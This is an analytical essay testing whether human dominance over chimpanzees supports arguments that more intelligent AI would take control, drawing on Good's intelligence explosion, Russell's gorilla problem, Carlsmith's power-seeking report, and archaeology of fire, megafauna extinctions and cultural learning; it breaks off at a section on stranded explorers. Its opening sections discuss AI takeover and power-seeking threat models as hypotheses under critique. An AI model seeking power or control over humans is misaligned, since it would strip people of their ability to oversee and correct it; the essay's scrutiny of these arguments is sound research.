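# Does intelligence alone give control over the world? Early humans as evidence about an intelligence explosion

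## Stating the argument from human dominance

In the argument from human dominance, the relation between humans and other animals is evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and now decide how much forest chimpanzees have left to live in. If intelligence explains that difference in power, machines more intelligent than humans could gain the same power over humans. People who make this argument worry about a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the future that humans cannot take back.

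Sceptics such as the writer David Chapman object that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, and that the technologies which gave them power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. (A commenter quotes Chapman's passage beneath gjm's online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.) If that is right, for most of their existence humans had big brains without having control. But how much this weakens the argument depends on what the argument claims, and people who use it rarely spell that out.

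### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to solve new problems and reach goals in many kinds of situations, as opposed to the knowledge and tools that other people supply. A traveller who has lost her phone in a city where she cannot read the signs uses intelligence when she finds the station by following people with suitcases. If she still had the phone, she would mostly be relying on other people's work.

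Control over the environment is the ability to change one's surroundings, including other species, to suit one's ends. A gardener who drains a wet corner, kills the slugs and plants beans has a little control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as extreme examples. Range, numbers, energy use and effects on other species can all measure control, but they can give different results. For example, a species may spread across a continent but change it little.

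Innate capacity is what a human brain can do because of its biology, before it learns from other people. A baby's ability to pick up whichever language surrounds it is innate, but the language itself is part of cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no single person could have invented them. The board game Go is a clearer example. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Future masters grow up playing against stronger players and draw on a vast store of recorded games. Nobody would expect even the most talented person, working the game out alone, to beat a low-ranked professional.

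Whether early humans can be evidence about intelligence and power depends on how intelligence is defined. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, follows the standard usage in computer science, where a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to serve its goals. He then defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Together, these definitions make "more intelligence brings more power" close to true by stipulation, so archaeological evidence can't test it. Carlsmith avoids this problem by defining intelligence as a loose cluster of abilities (planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering) and expressly excluding "achieving objectives" and "solving problems" in general. The definition used here mentions goals but excludes inherited knowledge and tools, which is enough to keep the link between intelligence and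 control an empirical question.

Intelligence also has no single scale. Russell points out that a search engine has very good memory but cannot plan at all, while the reverse is true of a chess program. So "more intelligent than humans" has to mean better than humans at most of the abilities in the cluster.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The chimpanzee comparison is usually paired with an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any that humans design, including, presumably, machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same, and Good concluded that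 there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Good did not offer this as a warning. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

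Good's argument is weakest in the step from "could design better machines" to "explosion". Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and each later generation manages only half the percentage gain of the one before. The machines keep improving, but their ability levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine's. If every generation instead gains 10 per cent, there is no ceiling, and if each generation also takes less time than the last, growth accelerates. Good's premises are consistent with all of these outcomes. Which one occurs depends on the returns to intelligence in design work, meaning how much more a designer achieves for each increase in intelligence, with other resources held fixed.

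In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the comparison with chimpanzees to describe what living alongside Good's machine would be like. Good did not mention chimpanzees in his argument.

### The argument in numbered premises

One of the best-known modern versions is Yudkowsky's short response to François Chollet, an AI researcher, in the MIRI reply. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that confers an almost supernatural ability to shape the environment. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. He argued that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in the practical ability to shape the world.

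Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review of his book *Human Compatible*, he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond the one humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. In his later essay, Russell gives the reasoning in three steps: humans owe their power over the world and its other species to intelligence, they will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and so they will need to keep power permanently over entities much stronger than they are. Popular retellings go further. In Campanella (2024), a newspaper-style commentary on AI risk, humans developed much bigger brains and this led to "effective world domination", with no intermediate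 steps given.

Spelled out, the argument needs more steps than any of these writers give it:

1. Humans have far more control over the environment than chimpanzees do, including control over what happens to chimpanzees.
2. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees.
3. Humans have that control because they are more intelligent.
4. What holds between humans and chimpanzees holds generally: when one kind of agent is much more intelligent than another, it gains control over the other.
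5. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
6. Therefore those AI systems will gain control over humans.

Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2 as statements about the present day. Premise 5 is a forecast about technology, and early humans have no bearing on it. The premises to test against the evidence from early humans are therefore 3 and 4.

Yudkowsky's own illustration shows how easily premise 3 can go wrong. To convey what a large cognitive gap looks like to those on the lower side of it, he imagines in the MIRI reply showing the design of a compressor-based air conditioner to someone in 1517, who could not recognise it as a way to cool a house because nobody yet knew how temperature depends on pressure. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, and the difference between them is accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky goes on to say that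 the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar and much larger. Perhaps it is, but the example gives no reason to attribute that gap to brains.

Premise 4 rests on one case. The essay by gjm tentatively makes this objection and looks for other cases. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards that share their range, yet leopards fairly often kill them, and chimpanzees do not reshape the landscape for their own purposes. He suspects that the human case reflects a qualitative divide between humans and other animals, and leaves open whether a similar divide separates humans from more intelligent beings. Vinding (2020) argues more firmly in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the step from chimpanzee to modern human is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. His objection does not dispute premise 3. Even if something about human minds explains human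 power, he would deny that the same relation holds between humans and more intelligent beings.

Carlsmith is the most careful of those who use the comparison, which he calls "suggestive, but far from airtight." He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice, and that human control over other species still has limits. People can also reasonably debate whether intelligence, even combined with culture and technology, best explains the control humans do have. He warns that the comparison may mislead because the roles of these factors, and of economic exchange, remain in dispute. More important than any of this, in his view, is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will steer much of how they build AI.

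His conclusion is correspondingly weaker than line 6. He argues that intelligent agents can be an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, so building agents much more intelligent than ourselves is playing with fire and calls for great caution. One can accept this while doubting premises 3 and 4 a good deal, since caution can be warranted even if the bad outcome is unlikely. The rest of his report does not rely on the comparison with chimpanzees, and makes a separate case about the incentives of AI systems to seek power.

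That separate case supplies a premise about aims, which the numbered argument lacks. Without one, an AI system might be able to control humans but have no reason to. Russell supposes that people will give machines fixed objectives and specify them badly. Early humans are poor evidence for or against this premise, because natural selection shaped their aims, while engineers will shape a machine's.

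### Three claims that come apart

Writers often treat three claims as one: that intelligence gave humans control of the world, that greater intelligence would give AI control, and that AI would quickly raise its own intelligence. An imaginary laboratory shows that these claims are only loosely connected.

Any one of three claims can be true while the other two are false: that intelligence gave humans control of the world, that a more intelligent AI would gain control, and that an AI would quickly raise its own intelligence. Suppose first that humans did gain control through intelligence. A laboratory has a machine cleverer than its makers, but the machine is locked away in a world where humans already hold the power stations, the money and the armies, and its engineers need ten years for each improvement. Only the historical claim is true in this case. Suppose instead that humans owe their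 position entirely to accumulated technique. The engineers still work slowly, but they give the machine all of that technique along with robots and a bank account, and its greater intelligence lets it outmanoeuvre everyone else who has the same tools. Only the claim about AI gaining control is then true. In a third case, human history is the same as in the second, but the machine stays locked away and rewrites itself every night. Within a month it is proving theorems that nobody can follow, yet it controls nothing, so only the claim about AI raising its own intelligence is true.

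People in this debate also hold these positions separately. Carlsmith does not treat a sudden leap in capability as essential to the danger. Yudkowsky, whom many people associate with self-improving AI, calls self-improvement "only one input" to the larger question of how capability grows in the MIRI reply. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch in three days and reached a level far above any human, without anything he would call recursive self-improvement. Go is one narrow task, so the program is evidence about speed but provides little evidence about general intelligence. Evidence about early humans bears directly on the historical claim. It bears on the claim about AI control only through premise 4, and on the claim about speed only if the human past contains something like a growth process in which gains in ability fed further gains.

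A count of arguments from the public debate suggests that the bare gap in intelligence carries rather little of the load. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 of them pessimistic, and grouped the supporting chains by mechanism:

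| Mechanism on the pessimistic side | Chains | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence with misaligned goals | 14 | 12 |
| Technology outpaces human control | 11 | 10 |
| Self-improving AI escapes control | 10 | 10 |
| Gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable | 6 | 4 |

The count of six chains from four speakers probably understates how common the idea is. The misalignment chains also depend on a sufficiently capable machine being able to override humanity, which restates premise 4, and speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated. Guests on one podcast are also an odd group to generalise from. The more useful finding may be that the two sides of the existential-risk debate disagreed disproportionately about causes. Koçak and colleagues traced about 40 per cent of the root disagreements in that debate to causal claims, which made up only 29 per cent of the premises.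 Factual claims made up 39 per cent of the premises and 19 per cent of the root disagreements.

### What "alone" means

The sceptic's point about early humans counts against some causal claims but not others. A necessary cause is one the effect cannot happen without. A sufficient cause produces the effect whatever else is in place. A cause that makes the difference between two otherwise similar cases is present in one and absent from the other. Suppose two neighbours own the same model of car, both with full tanks, but one car won't start because its battery is flat. Fuel is necessary for starting either car, but it isn't sufficient. Since both cars have fuel, it doesn't explain why only one starts.

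To say that intelligence alone gives control is to say that it is sufficient. Carlsmith's comparison of chimpanzees with mice counts against that, at least for a gap in intelligence of that size. So does Carlsmith's remark that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Neither case shows that intelligence is unnecessary, and it is hard to picture animals with the minds of chimpanzees running a city like Tokyo, even with unlimited time to practise.

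Which cause explains a difference in control depends on which two cases are compared. Modern humans differ from modern chimpanzees in both innate capacity and cumulative culture, so comparing them cannot show which of the two gave humans control. If humans of 100,000 years ago had about the same innate capacity as modern humans, that capacity cannot explain why modern humans have more control. Chapman's objection relies on this second comparison, and the chimpanzee argument relies on the first. Both could be correct if intelligence was necessary all along and something else determined when humans gained control. A defender of the argument can then make the narrower claim that intelligence is enough to give control to an agent that already has the accumulated knowledge. That may be the claim that matters for AI, since developers can give a machine the record of what humans know.

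All of this assumes that early humans had modern brains but little control over the world, so we first establish what they controlled and when. We then ask whether individual intelligence or accumulated knowledge made the difference. Next, we look at the long record of human growth for signs that gains led to further gains, as Good's argument requires. After that, we check whether the arguments on either side prove too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. We can decide what carries over to AI only after answering these questions.

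## Checking what early humans controlled, and when

David Chapman claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for a long time and pulled ahead only in the last few thousand years. Archaeologists can check this. "Humans" could mean either our species, *Homo sapiens*, or the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old and also includes the Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*.

Chimpanzees have little control over the world. They live only in equatorial Africa and use simple tools such as stripped twigs and hammerstones. The human lineage had passed them in at least one respect, toolmaking, before *Homo* existed. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* dates the oldest simple stone tools to 2.6 million years ago. Their makers had small brains and archaic bodies, but they struck sharp flakes off stone cores and used them to butcher grazing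 animals. According to the article, modern apes cannot learn to make such flakes deliberately, even with intensive coaching. Nobody knows whether the toolmakers hunted those animals or scavenged them.

### Fire

Fire is a better test, because it gives warmth, light, cooked food and protection from predators. "Control of fire" can mean carrying home a burning branch from a wildfire, keeping a fire alight, or lighting a new one. The earliest evidence for lighting fires is more than half a million years younger than the earliest evidence for using them.

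*New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on small-mammal bones from the South African cave. Most came from the prey of barn owls, which had dropped their pellets on the cave floor. Burnt bone glows under blue light when viewed through a red filter, and infrared spectroscopy detects changes caused by strong heat. In the older of two layers, which is between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old, all 32 white and grey bones tested as burnt by both methods. The team had chosen these bones by colour, so the result doesn't show what share of all the bones burned. Wildfires don't burn inside deep caves, so somebody probably carried the fire in. The bones don't show that anybody cooked, because owls had left them where the fire burned. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think that early *Homo* could only collect fire from the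 landscape and keep it going until it went out.

*Neandertal Cold Adaptation*, a review of how Neanderthals coped with cold, calls the evidence for controlled fire a million years ago controversial. There is reason for caution at Wonderwerk itself, where an earlier excavator thought a white patch deeper in the deposit might be a hearth, but microscopic study later found no ash or burning there.

The oldest good evidence of people lighting fires comes from Barnham in Suffolk and is about 400,000 years old. Josh Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, describes patches of flint reddened and cracked by heat, sediment that had burned repeatedly, and two small pieces of pyrite. Pyrite sparks when struck against flint and does not occur naturally in that landscape. Until this discovery, the direct evidence of fire-making before *Homo sapiens* was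 a few dozen Neanderthal handaxes from France, about 50,000 years old, according to the research paper quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Earliest evidence for humans making fire* (2025). That evidence was weak because, as *Use it or lose it* objects, the researchers who studied the handaxes found no pyrite on them and did not run their comparison experiments blind.

The people at Barnham were probably early Neanderthals. No human fossils have been found there, so this is a guess based on a skull of about the same age from Swanscombe. If "humans" means the whole genus, Chapman's claim is therefore false by 400,000 years ago at the latest. People who could light a fire could stay warm through an English winter and keep lions away at night, and no chimpanzee can do either. Later Neanderthals also butchered dozens of elephants, of a species larger than any alive today, at Neumark-Nord in Germany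 about 125,000 years ago.

### From the first *Homo sapiens* to industry

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at roughly 300,000 years. *Australia's First Peoples* (Archer, Akerman and colleagues, 2025) puts the arrival of people in Australia at about 65,000 years ago. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews when large animals disappeared from each part of the world.

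| Event | Years ago | What people controlled | How firm the date is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stone tools | 2.6 million | Cutting edges, and so meat from large carcasses | Firm as a minimum; Scientific American mentions older cut marks on bone |
| Fire carried into a cave | 1.79–1.07 million | Warmth and light while a fire lasted | Wide range; Marin-Monfort and colleagues favour the older end |
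| Fire lit at will | 400,000 | Heat and light on demand | Good for Barnham; older sites may turn up |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 | Nothing that other humans are known to have lacked | Depends on which skulls count; Scientific American has 200,000 |
| Early dispersals that failed | 210,000–90,000 | A temporary foothold in the Near East, perhaps Greece | Fairly firm for Israel, disputed for Greece |
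| Lasting spread out of Africa | 65,000–50,000 | Living space across Asia and Australia | Disputed by about 15,000 years |
| Large animals vanish in Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 | Perhaps which species survived | Fair; the cause is in dispute |
| Neanderthals disappear | About 40,000 | Europe and western Asia, without rival humans | Firm to within a few thousand years |
| Large animals vanish in the Americas | From 20,000–15,000 until 7,000–5,000 | As in Australia | Good for the main losses, less so for the last survivors |
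| Large animals vanish in Eurasia | 60,000–5,000, region by region | As in Australia | Varies by species |
| Large animals vanish in Africa | Some losses over 700,000, others recent | Unclear; fewer species vanished | Poor for the early losses |
| Farming | From about 11,500 | The breeding of plants and animals | Firm, though the change was gradual |
| Cities | 6,000–5,000 | The labour and stored food of thousands | Firm; large villages are older |
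| Industry | About 250 | Fossil fuel | Written records |

*Homo sapiens* lived on and off in what is now Israel between about 180,000 and 90,000 years ago, but those groups died out or withdrew, and Neanderthals later lived in the same region. People outside Africa today descend almost entirely from a later dispersal from Africa. An observer 100,000 years ago would have had no reason to expect our species to dominate, and anyone who dates the start of human dominance to that period is reading today's dominance back into the past. Scientific American credits the eventual success of *Homo sapiens* as much to chance events, such as swings in climate, as to its talents.

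### What killed the large animals

The loss of large animals is the strongest evidence that people greatly changed the world long before farming. According to Svenning and colleagues, only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000, and Australia lost every land species over 50 kilograms. If people caused these losses, hunter-gatherers were transforming continents 50,000 years ago.

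Svenning and colleagues argue that they did. Their best evidence, I think most readers would agree, is a comparison with earlier ice ages.

Earlier ice ages were as severe as the last one or worse, but none wiped out the continents' largest animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived through every change of climate for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America before they vanished. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, as would be expected if spreading human populations caused them. New Zealand, for example, lost its giant birds only about 600 years ago.

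Finer dating also helps test whether climate change made large plant-eaters rare. Certain fungi grow on dung, so fewer of their spores end up in lake mud when these animals decline. In Australia, spore counts fell about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. In eastern North America, they fell 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the cold snap that many had blamed. Climate is harder to rule out in south-eastern Brazil, where a decline overlaps with a wet period.

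Direct evidence of killing, however, is thin, especially in Australia. The best-known piece was a kangaroo shinbone from Mammoth Cave with a deep cut, which Archer and other colleagues had once interpreted as a sign of butchery. Archer and colleagues have now scanned the bone and found that it was cut after it had dried and cracked, so people were probably collecting a fossil. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*, a study of proteins in extinct Australian animals, describes the causes of the extinctions there as poorly understood. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* finds that the evidence doesn't settle whether hunting, climate or both were responsible. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* attributes species' vulnerability partly to environmental change.

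The missing kill sites are probably only weak evidence against hunting as the cause of extinction. If a species numbers a million and deaths exceed births by 1 per cent of the population each year, it will be gone in under 1,400 years, and no single generation of hunters need notice the decline. A few thousand extra deaths a year, scattered over a continent, would leave very few bones for archaeologists to find 45,000 years later. But a drying climate could produce the same small deficit, so this calculation removes an objection to the hunting explanation without providing evidence for it.

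The date when people reached Australia matters more. *Collagen fingerprinting* reports that nearly 90 per cent of the large species were extinct by about 46,000 years ago. If people arrived 65,000 years ago, they lived beside these animals for some 19,000 years, and hunting alone would have had to shrink the animals' populations by an average of less than a tenth of a per cent a year. If they arrived 50,000 years ago, the overlap was about 4,000 years, which is easily consistent with extinction by hunting. Genetic evidence favours the later date, because Aboriginal Australians carry Neanderthal DNA from interbreeding that geneticists place at roughly 50,000 to 45,000 years ago. On balance, people look like the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, though there is more room for doubt in Australia than Svenning and colleagues allow.

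### When did humans gain control?

The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | First clear lead over chimpanzees (years ago) | Largest jump (years ago) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | Just under 2 million, when *Homo* left Africa | 65,000–15,000 |
| Population | Between 70,000 and 12,000 | The last 300 |
| Energy use per head | At least 400,000 | The last 250 |
| Effects on other species | About 50,000, perhaps much earlier | 50,000–10,000, and again today |

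Chapman's case is strongest on population. Klotz gives a figure of perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago, roughly the number of chimpanzees alive now, though the human figure is very uncertain and people have since reduced the number of chimpanzees. Energy use follows a different pattern. A person's food supplies about 100 watts and a campfire adds to that, but the large increase came with coal and oil, and the world average is now over 2,000 watts per person.

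Someone who judges control by effects on other species will date it to around 50,000 years ago, someone who judges by population to around 10,000, and someone who judges by energy use perhaps to 250. But control requires that the changes serve someone's ends, and none of these measures shows whether they did. Hunters who wiped out their own food supply had an enormous effect, but presumably not one they wanted. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen but had no ends. Domestication is clearer evidence of control, because people bred animals and plants for their own purposes, starting with dogs from wolves at least 14,000 years ago and later including wheat and cattle.

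Chapman's claim is therefore false as he states it, because the spread of humans and the extinctions linked to them both came earlier than "a few thousand years" ago. A weaker version of the claim holds, because a large-brained species still controlled little for a long time. For some 200,000 years, *Homo sapiens* was sparse, lived mostly in Africa, and had no known lead over the Neanderthals.

If Svenning and colleagues are right, early humans had great power without cities, since people who had no towns wiped out most of the largest animals on three continents. A commenter beneath *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* goes too far in doubting that people before farming and cities would look much more intelligent than chimpanzees. The commenter asks why, if humans are so smart, they took over 100,000 years to work out how plants grow. Another commenter replies that this badly underestimates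 hunter-gatherers, who had to learn elaborate ways of cooking and grinding their food.

### Whether a short run of success counts

Klotz objects to all of these measures. He argues that humans choose technology and environmental change as the signs of success, then conclude that humans are the most successful species. He proposes instead to measure how long a lineage lasts before it goes extinct. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years without general intelligence, 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Animals survived mass extinctions if they were small, ate many things or could shelter underground, and brain size does not appear among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites a finding that larger-brained mammals run a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly. Humans have also invented nuclear weapons and may invent worse. He concludes that the 300,000 years *Homo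 sapiens* has existed is far too short a time to show that general intelligence is an advantage, and that it may even make long-term survival less likely.

The modest half of this conclusion is sound, but the comparison behind it is uneven. It sets one species, *Homo sapiens*, against horseshoe crabs, sharks and cyanobacteria, which are whole groups of species. Scientific American puts the average lifespan of a mammal species at three to four million years. Humans have existed for about a tenth of that time, so nobody can say yet whether they will outlast the average. Klotz also picks his long-lived lineages because they survived. A fair test would include the many lineages without general intelligence that died out.

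The claim that intelligence may be negative for survival has less support. Klotz concedes that no animal with general intelligence has ever faced a mass extinction, so the fossil record cannot show how one would fare. His argument about nuclear weapons is more serious. But a species can only threaten itself that way if it already has a great deal of power, so the argument casts doubt on whether control lasts rather than on whether intelligence brings it.

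### Whether modern behaviour appeared suddenly

Chapman's objection depends on early *Homo sapiens* having had minds much like ours. If some change in the brain made people far more intelligent 77,000 years ago, the long period before it is no longer a counterexample, because people were less intelligent then. The date when "modern behaviour" began therefore matters. Archaeologists use this term for ornaments, engravings and other signs that people used symbols.

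Scientific American argues that symbolic behaviour began suddenly. The earliest overtly symbolic objects it recognises are two pieces of ochre engraved with regular patterns, from Blombos Cave in South Africa. They are about 77,000 years old, much younger than the species. Earlier toolmaking is consistent with a sudden start, since new types of tool appeared only at intervals of hundreds of thousands of years. The article suggests that a cultural stimulus, quite plausibly the invention of language, set off an ability people already had, rather than that a new kind of brain appeared. If so, a sudden change in behaviour would be compatible with Chapman's objection.

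The case for a gradual start relies on older, scattered finds. *Burn Selection*, a paper on fire and human evolution, reports that people heated stone to improve their tools somewhere between 174,000 and 72,000 years ago. Shell beads from Morocco are around 140,000 years old. Neanderthals had some of these abilities as well. *The “Archeology of the Light”* describes six structures they built 176,000 years ago from about 400 broken cave formations at Bruniquel in France. The structures are in total darkness, 336 metres from the cave entrance. None of this proves that the builders used symbols, but it makes a single, sudden change 77,000 years ago look unlikely, especially since older sites are rarer and wood, hide and body paint rot away.

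Skull measurements can't settle what early humans controlled, or when. Brains grew in at least three separate lineages of *Homo*, according to Scientific American, and old technologies continued after larger-brained species appeared. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, and elephant brains are about three times as large as ours. The earliest *Homo sapiens* skulls had as much space inside as modern ones but were longer and lower, and nobody knows whether the later change in shape affected thinking.

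Genetics gives better evidence about early minds. The ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from everyone else's well over 100,000 years ago, yet children from every living population learn language and symbols equally well. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors could already do this. The groups interbred somewhat after separating, so this is not proof, but it favours Chapman's assumption about early minds over the idea of a late change in the brain.

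### Whether farming had to wait for the climate

If early humans had minds like ours, the climate is one possible explanation for why they went some 290,000 years without farming. The last ice age was cold and dry, with less carbon dioxide in the air for plants to use, and temperatures in some regions jumped by many degrees within decades. A group that had spent generations improving a crop could lose it when the local climate changed. The present warm period, the Holocene, began about 11,700 years ago and brought much steadier conditions, and farming began in south-western Asia soon after.

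Farming also began independently in China, the Americas and New Guinea over the following several thousand years. Luck is unlikely to explain this timing, because the Holocene makes up about 4 per cent of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If farming had been equally likely to start at any time, the odds against even three separate beginnings all falling in the Holocene would be about 17,000 to one. Something must have changed, and a change in climate could affect people on opposite sides of an ocean at once. Growing populations and knowledge might also have made farming more likely everywhere, but it would be odd for this to happen at such similar times among people who had no contact.

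A steady climate was probably necessary for farming to last, but it was not sufficient. An earlier warm period, from roughly 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, lasted about as long as the Holocene has, and nobody is known to have farmed in it. Within the Holocene, people in many places with suitable weather went on hunting and gathering for thousands of years. People by the Sea of Galilee were already gathering and grinding wild cereals about 23,000 years ago, in the depths of the ice age, so they knew a good deal about plants long before they depended on crops. The long delay before farming is therefore weak evidence that early humans lacked intelligence, since for most of that time even very clever people might have had little chance of farming successfully in the climate they lived in.

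## Finding whether individual intelligence or accumulated knowledge made the difference

Early *Homo sapiens* probably had minds like ours but controlled little for a long time, so a modern brain can't have been enough by itself. Researchers on both sides of this debate accept that people need both intelligence and accumulated knowledge. They disagree about whether people mainly think their way to solutions and then share them, or mainly inherit solutions that none of them could have thought of.

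### Solving problems within a lifetime

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". A niche is a species' role in its ecosystem, and in their view the human role is to beat other species by reasoning about cause and effect. Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), explains why this would be an advantage. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Predators evolve better weapons and prey evolve better defences over thousands of generations, but people can work out how to overcome a defence within a lifetime. Somebody who discovers that soaking removes a plant's poison can eat the plant this year, and the plant can only respond by evolving.

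Pinker's example, taken from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects that gather at its entrance. They burn crusty material from old termite nests, which smokes heavily, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke coming out of the ground shows them the other entrances, which they seal. Then they listen for the animal and dig. Once, when they had dug several holes and found nothing, a man knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. He snapped the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the ground to show how far the burrow ran. They found the armadillo on the next attempt.

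Pinker gives culture a role, since he says the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. Language matters a great deal in his account, because a person who explains a trick to a neighbour still has the trick. But somebody first understands the problem, and teaching then spreads the solution.

### Copying what nobody could work out

In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reject that order. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and guessing what others think. But they deny that anybody is smart enough to work out alone what even the simplest foraging society knows. Henrich later expanded the argument into a book, *The Secret of Our Success*.

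Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, where winters averaged between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with needles that left holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees for firewood, so they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat in them. They also had no good wood for bows, so they built short ones from driftwood, horn or antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back, because the back of a bow stretches and sinew is strong under tension. Someone with a parka but no lamp would have had no way to melt ice for drinking water.

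Boyd and colleagues explain how a community could arrive at such a bow without anybody designing it. Small changes to a fairly good bow are about as likely to improve it as to spoil it, while large changes nearly always spoil it. A bowyer who works alone can make a few improvements before she dies, but if her apprentices copy the improved bow, they start where she stopped. They don't need to know which features matter, because copying the thickness, taper and plaiting of the best archer's bow reproduces the useful feature along with the useless ones.

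Mistakes can help too. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting by attaching a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, made even cruder versions, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the kayak straight, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into a proper keel.

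Easy copying alone would not produce this. Suppose a good fishing spot is worth 10 units of food but finding one takes effort worth 2 units, so people who search for themselves end up with 8. The first few copiers skip that effort and get the full 10, so copying spreads, and more and more people copy other copiers whose information is out of date. Once copiers are right only 80 per cent of the time, they also average 8, and copying stops spreading. Everybody is then as well off as before anyone copied. Boyd and colleagues conclude that learning from others helps a population only if it increases the supply of good solutions. It can do this if people copy when a problem is hard and think for themselves when it is easy, if small improvements add up, or if learners copy the most successful people.

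If people reason their way to their tools and customs, they should usually know why these work, whereas people who copy them need not. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain fish that often carry toxins. They agree on which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. In experiments, children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy the pointless steps along with the necessary ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. So people can keep a useful practice going without understanding it, though somebody may have understood it when it began.

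A complicated object also doesn't prove that its maker was clever. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of species without cultural learning. Termites, for example, build ventilated mounds. But natural selection took a very long time to produce those mounds, while people can improve a kayak in 50 years.

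### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans differ from apes mainly in learning from others, the difference should appear early in life and mostly on social tasks. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as cups were moved, comparing amounts and choosing a tool that would work. In the social tasks, subjects had to copy a demonstrated solution, follow a person's gaze or pointing, or work out what somebody was trying to do.

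| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that human children have a special early talent for social learning rather than greater general intelligence. The result fits the cultural niche explanation well, but the test conditions weren't quite equal. A human ran every session, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species, and they also had a parent in the room.

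Age is the bigger problem. Many of the chimpanzees were adolescents or adults, while the children were only two and a half. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), a review chapter, gives the rule of thumb that great apes can normally reach the level of a three-and-a-half-year-old child but do not go beyond it. A tie with children this young therefore shows little about how well humans and chimpanzees can eventually reason about physical things. It also can't show whether older children pull ahead because their brains mature or because adults have taught them more.

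### Explorers without local knowledge

Boyd and colleagues use stranded explorers as a natural experiment. The explorers have modern human brains but lack the knowledge of local people. If intelligence is what lets people adapt, the explorers should be able to work out how to live there.

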